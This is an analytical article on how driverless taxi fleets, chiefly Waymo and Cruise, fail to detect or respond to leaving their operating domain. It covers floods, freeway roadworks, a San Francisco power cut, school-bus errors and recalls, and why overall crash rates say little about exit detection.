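On 20 May, a month after Waymo tightened its weather limits, more than two inches (about 50 mm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers for restricting operations took effect. The weather controls therefore failed to detect the domain exit for the whole fleet. It is unclear whether the car itself detected the water.

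Another Atlanta car, carrying the journalist Rachael Knudsen, repeatedly tried to get through flooded streets. She told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that it first got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. If the car was pulling over because of the water, it had detected that it was outside its domain but chose a stopping place that was also outside it. Waymo said one car in Atlanta needed recovery and a handful of others were temporarily held up. Waymo kept the service closed for a week.

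The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. In such a flood, safety would depend on the car's own response to the water, which the recall report describes as defective.

Waymo had time to act before a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November. The company followed the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency officials, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. The city centre received 58.7 mm of rain that day, nearly as much as in an average November. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymo cars were stranded in flooded streets.

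One driverless car stopped at the junction of Oak Street and Cole Street and blocked the lane with the least water. Another stood disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, said that her car stopped in a flooded junction and that staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

The car on Oak Street probably detected that it had left its domain but responded badly. It stopped, as the San Antonio car should have done, but in a place where other traffic needed to pass. The car on Bayshore Boulevard may have stopped because it detected the water, or it may have driven in and broken down. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies on press reports that are not detailed enough to show which happened.

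Reducing the fleet lowers the number of stuck cars roughly in proportion. If one car in 100 gets stuck in a storm, 1,000 cars on the road produce ten obstructions and 500 produce five. Each remaining car is just as likely to get stuck unless the company keeps it off the streets most likely to flood.

Waymo has paused its service in San Francisco in response to different kinds of evidence. On 25 December 2025, it paused after an official flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). On 18 November 2026, it paused when some streets were already flooded. Five days later, it stopped the service at 4 a.m., before the next storm, citing forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official advice to avoid travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

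Waymo's early pause took its taxis off the road during Thanksgiving week, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company gave no date for resuming service.

### Closed roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), and both later caused problems for the cars.

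The first documented cases were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway roadworks that the road authority had scheduled. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the fleet's awareness of closures.

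On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the Bay Area and drove between the cones marking the closure of the neighbouring lane. Waymo says this happened because its system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a drive through roadworks that month, saying he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance and felt the car speed up.

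The Phoenix entries are the clearest missed exits in these reports, assuming that the domain excluded closed roads. They also look avoidable, because the road authority had scheduled the closures. The Bay Area entries are harder to classify because Waymo's "and/or" allows two explanations, perhaps for different cars. A car may have missed the exit because it did not recognise the cones as a closure, or it may have noticed the exit but responded badly by swerving through the cones to avoid something else.

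Seven cars made the same kind of error on one day, a risk particular to fleets that share software. Human drivers also misread roadworks, but each makes a separate mistake. If the software misreads a layout of cones, every car that arrives may fail in the same way until somebody closes the road to the fleet. The seven entries are weaker evidence of a general miss rate than seven failures at unrelated sites would be.

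Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to update their software. The new version recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car enters one. It resumed freeway rides on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the software.

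On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were performing a traffic break on Interstate 280, slowing all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of the taxi to slow it down. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their "recurring incursions" into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

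The DMV has not publicly explained why the June remedy failed at Burlingame, so the case could be a missed domain exit or a wrong response. The traffic break looks more like a description gap. An open freeway with police cars on it was presumably inside the domain, but the car did not respond correctly to what the police were doing. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the recall report mentions this improvement only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone.

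### A power cut across a third of the city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. When the software is uncertain, a car may request confirmation from remote staff that it can proceed, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

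According to Waymo's filing with the Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the remote staff began to receive far more requests than usual, and their replies slowed. Some cars waited at the junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

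The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, almost two per car. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the other cases staff had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops were ordinary waits in traffic, so the count overstates the number of failures at dark traffic lights.

When driverless cars rely on a remote centre for help, a small rise in demand can cause long delays. Suppose the centre can answer ten requests a minute. At nine a minute, the queue usually stays short. At twelve, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one waits six minutes for an answer. Cars stuck behind them may then need help too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that driverless companies lack good systems for handling requests beyond their capacity, and notes that some of the stopped taxis blocked others.

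The driverless cars also obstructed emergency crews and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters sent to the electrical substation where the power cut began had to move another. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

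Dispatchers also sent two messages telling driverless car companies to avoid the area around a fire in Chinatown. A Waymo car blocked an emergency vehicle on its way there, though the records don't show whether the car was already in the area before the first message. The company had no effective way to clear a car from the area quickly, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

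Waymo designed its cars to cross dark junctions, so no single car clearly left its domain because of the lights. The failure was closer to a fleet-level description gap. The system could handle one dark junction, or many spread over a day, but only as long as remote staff could answer the cars' requests. A list of road and weather conditions does not include that limit. Philip Koopman made a similar distinction in Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

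The cars' stopping in junctions to wait was a separate failure. Smith sees this as a reason to adopt his stricter standard for minimal risk conditions, which would require a car to move out of traffic while it waits for a remote reply.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The regional marker gives cars outside information about the outage, so they request confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue, though each car must then handle more junctions without confirmation. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing and agreed that the industry relies too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to CDLLife.

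### School buses, a failure inside the domain

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA that December, traces the error to a software release of 20 August.

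Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system could wrongly classify a car that was correctly waiting for a bus as blocking it, and drive the car away to make room. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

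This failure happened inside the domain. School buses are ordinary on city streets, so a perfect domain monitor would have correctly let the car continue. As with a description gap, the domain allowed a situation that the system handled badly. However, the fault appeared only with the August release, so the cause was a software error rather than a condition that nobody had considered. Waymo corrected it with an update between 5 and 17 November.

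The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo announced software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted the cars to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. That restriction would have been easy to enforce with a map and a clock. It would have protected children near schools even if the software was still faulty, but it would not have covered buses that stop elsewhere on their routes.

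Like the freeway incidents in May, the school bus error involved two conflicting goals. The car was supposed to avoid both passing the bus and obstructing it, and it prioritized the wrong goal. Better sensors or a stricter domain monitor would not have corrected that.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows how a fallback manoeuvre can cause harm. Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard but hit her before stopping.

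The Cruise taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The taxi moved off with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching about 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. In its recall report that November, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise described the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have stayed still.

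The street, the hour and the weather were ordinary for a Cruise taxi, so the collision was not a domain exit in the usual sense, though it triggered the same kind of fallback. The system correctly determined that normal driving had to end, but it misjudged what had happened and chose its next manoeuvre on that basis. Any fallback that depends on the car's perception has this weakness, because a crash, a flood or a damaged sensor can degrade perception just when the car needs to choose a manoeuvre.

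The case also shows that the roadside is not always the best place to stop. Smith rightly criticizes taxis that halt in live lanes when traffic lights are dark, and China's new standard makes the roadside the normal stopping place. But after a car has hit a person, moving to the roadside can be much worse than staying put. A stopping rule therefore needs an exception for collisions in which someone may be under or against the vehicle, and the exception has to apply even when the person's position is uncertain.

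California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The DMV accused the company of withholding information about the car's second movement, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. The California State Assembly describes Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. Cruise's false report is also a reason to be cautious about evidence from recalls, because companies write the accounts of their own failures.

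### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

Waymo's flood recall reduced the cars' operating domain as an interim remedy, whereas recalls usually repair a part or replace software. Waymo had the legal and technical means to impose the smaller domain overnight because it owned all the cars. Restrictions on freeway driving followed the same approach.

| Date in 2026 | Who narrowed the domain | What changed | What followed |
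|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Waymo | Fewer trips where fast roads might flood | Cars stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| After the Phoenix incidents | Waymo | Freeway driving restricted until the fleet handled closures better | Seven cars in roadworks on 18 May |
| 19 May | Waymo | Freeway driving restricted again | Rides resumed on 25 June; three cars in roadworks on 5 November |
| 11 November | California DMV | No driverless cars on the state's freeways | Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere |

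The main advantage of restricting the domain, rather than adding a capability, is speed. The weather controls reached every car on the day of the flood, whereas the first cars received the roadworks software four weeks after the Bay Area incidents. Restricting the domain also requires less new evidence of safety, as long as the existing evidence covers the remaining roads and weather.

A boundary on a map is easier to enforce than a limit on weather, as with California's deployment permits. The freeway failures in the table happened after Waymo had lifted or loosened its restriction, but the Atlanta cars got stuck while the flood limit was in place.

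Excluding a road also moves traffic elsewhere. A taxi barred from the freeway takes a longer route through city streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists but drives more slowly. Waymo's filings contain no estimate of the net effect on risk. Excluding freeways is worthwhile only if the taxis' risk there is considerable or very uncertain, and the DMV evidently thought the exclusion was worthwhile because construction workers were exposed.

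The DMV's 2026 freeway order narrowed Waymo's permitted domain but left its city service running, whereas in 2023 the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations. The rules California adopted in April 2026 allow restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. To regain freeway access, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This is close to a requirement for exit detection, though the DMV has not published a minimum detection rate.

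### Other driverless fleets

Much less public information is available about other fleets. In China, at least a hundred taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). A mass stop could come from a lost connection, a software fault or a shared response to unusual conditions. Only the last would be a domain exit, so the case cannot be classified without a technical account.

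Press reports in August 2025 said that another Baidu taxi had fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing and that its passenger was not hurt. The incident resembles the missed domain exits in Phoenix, but the reports do not show whether the car failed to detect the pit and any barriers around it, or detected them and chose a bad path.

The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Little can be inferred about the cause or the car's domain from the existence of an investigation. Tesla's earlier taxi service in Austin began in 2025 with company staff in the cars. Tesla withheld the narrative sections of its 2025 federal crash reports as confidential, so outsiders couldn't use them to classify a failure.

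Driverless trucks have driven fewer miles, on simpler routes. Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather, and added night driving that summer. This gradual expansion is the reverse of Waymo's experience in 2026. It limits how often a truck meets the edge of its domain, but it does not show how reliably the truck would detect a sudden storm halfway along the route. The lack of a public case does not show this either, because a truck that stopped safely for such a storm would normally produce no recall report.

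### Why crash rates do not measure exit detection

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, according to Potter. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles fell. The newspaper's analysis of federal data also found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries.

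These figures help show whether the service as a whole is safer than human driving, but they are weak evidence about the domain monitor, because nearly all the miles are driven inside the domain. A hypothetical fleet shows how little the monitor may affect the result. Suppose it drives 100 million miles and has 80 crashes with injuries, compared with 444 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Suppose also that its cars leave their domain once every 10,000 miles, that the monitor misses one exit in five, and that one missed exit in 500 leads to an injury. Missed exits would then account for about 4 of the 80 crashes.

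| Share of exits missed | Missed exits | Injuries from missed exits | All crashes with injuries | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 76 | 83% |
| One in five | 2,000 | 4 | 80 | 82% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 96 | 78% |

The fleet with no working monitor would still look far safer than human drivers. The real numbers may be quite different, but no one could infer them from the overall rate. The past average would also be a poor guide to future injuries if missed exits became more dangerous, for example because the fleet expanded to cities with frequent flash floods.

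Some of the harm described in this section does not count as a crash with injuries. The car in Salado Creek was empty. The three cars that drove into roadworks in November hit nobody, although construction workers were in such zones. A 40-minute ambulance delay may harm a patient without any collision. Pauses in service also affect the comparison with human drivers, because a fleet that stays off the road in severe storms avoids some of the worst conditions, while human drivers continue to crash in them. Unless the comparison adjusts for weather, part of the reduction in crashes comes from the choice of when to drive.

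The recall reports cannot be used to calculate a missed-exit rate either, because they list only failures. Thirteen cars entered roadworks in the incidents that Waymo dated to April and May, but the company did not report how many others encountered a closure and turned away.
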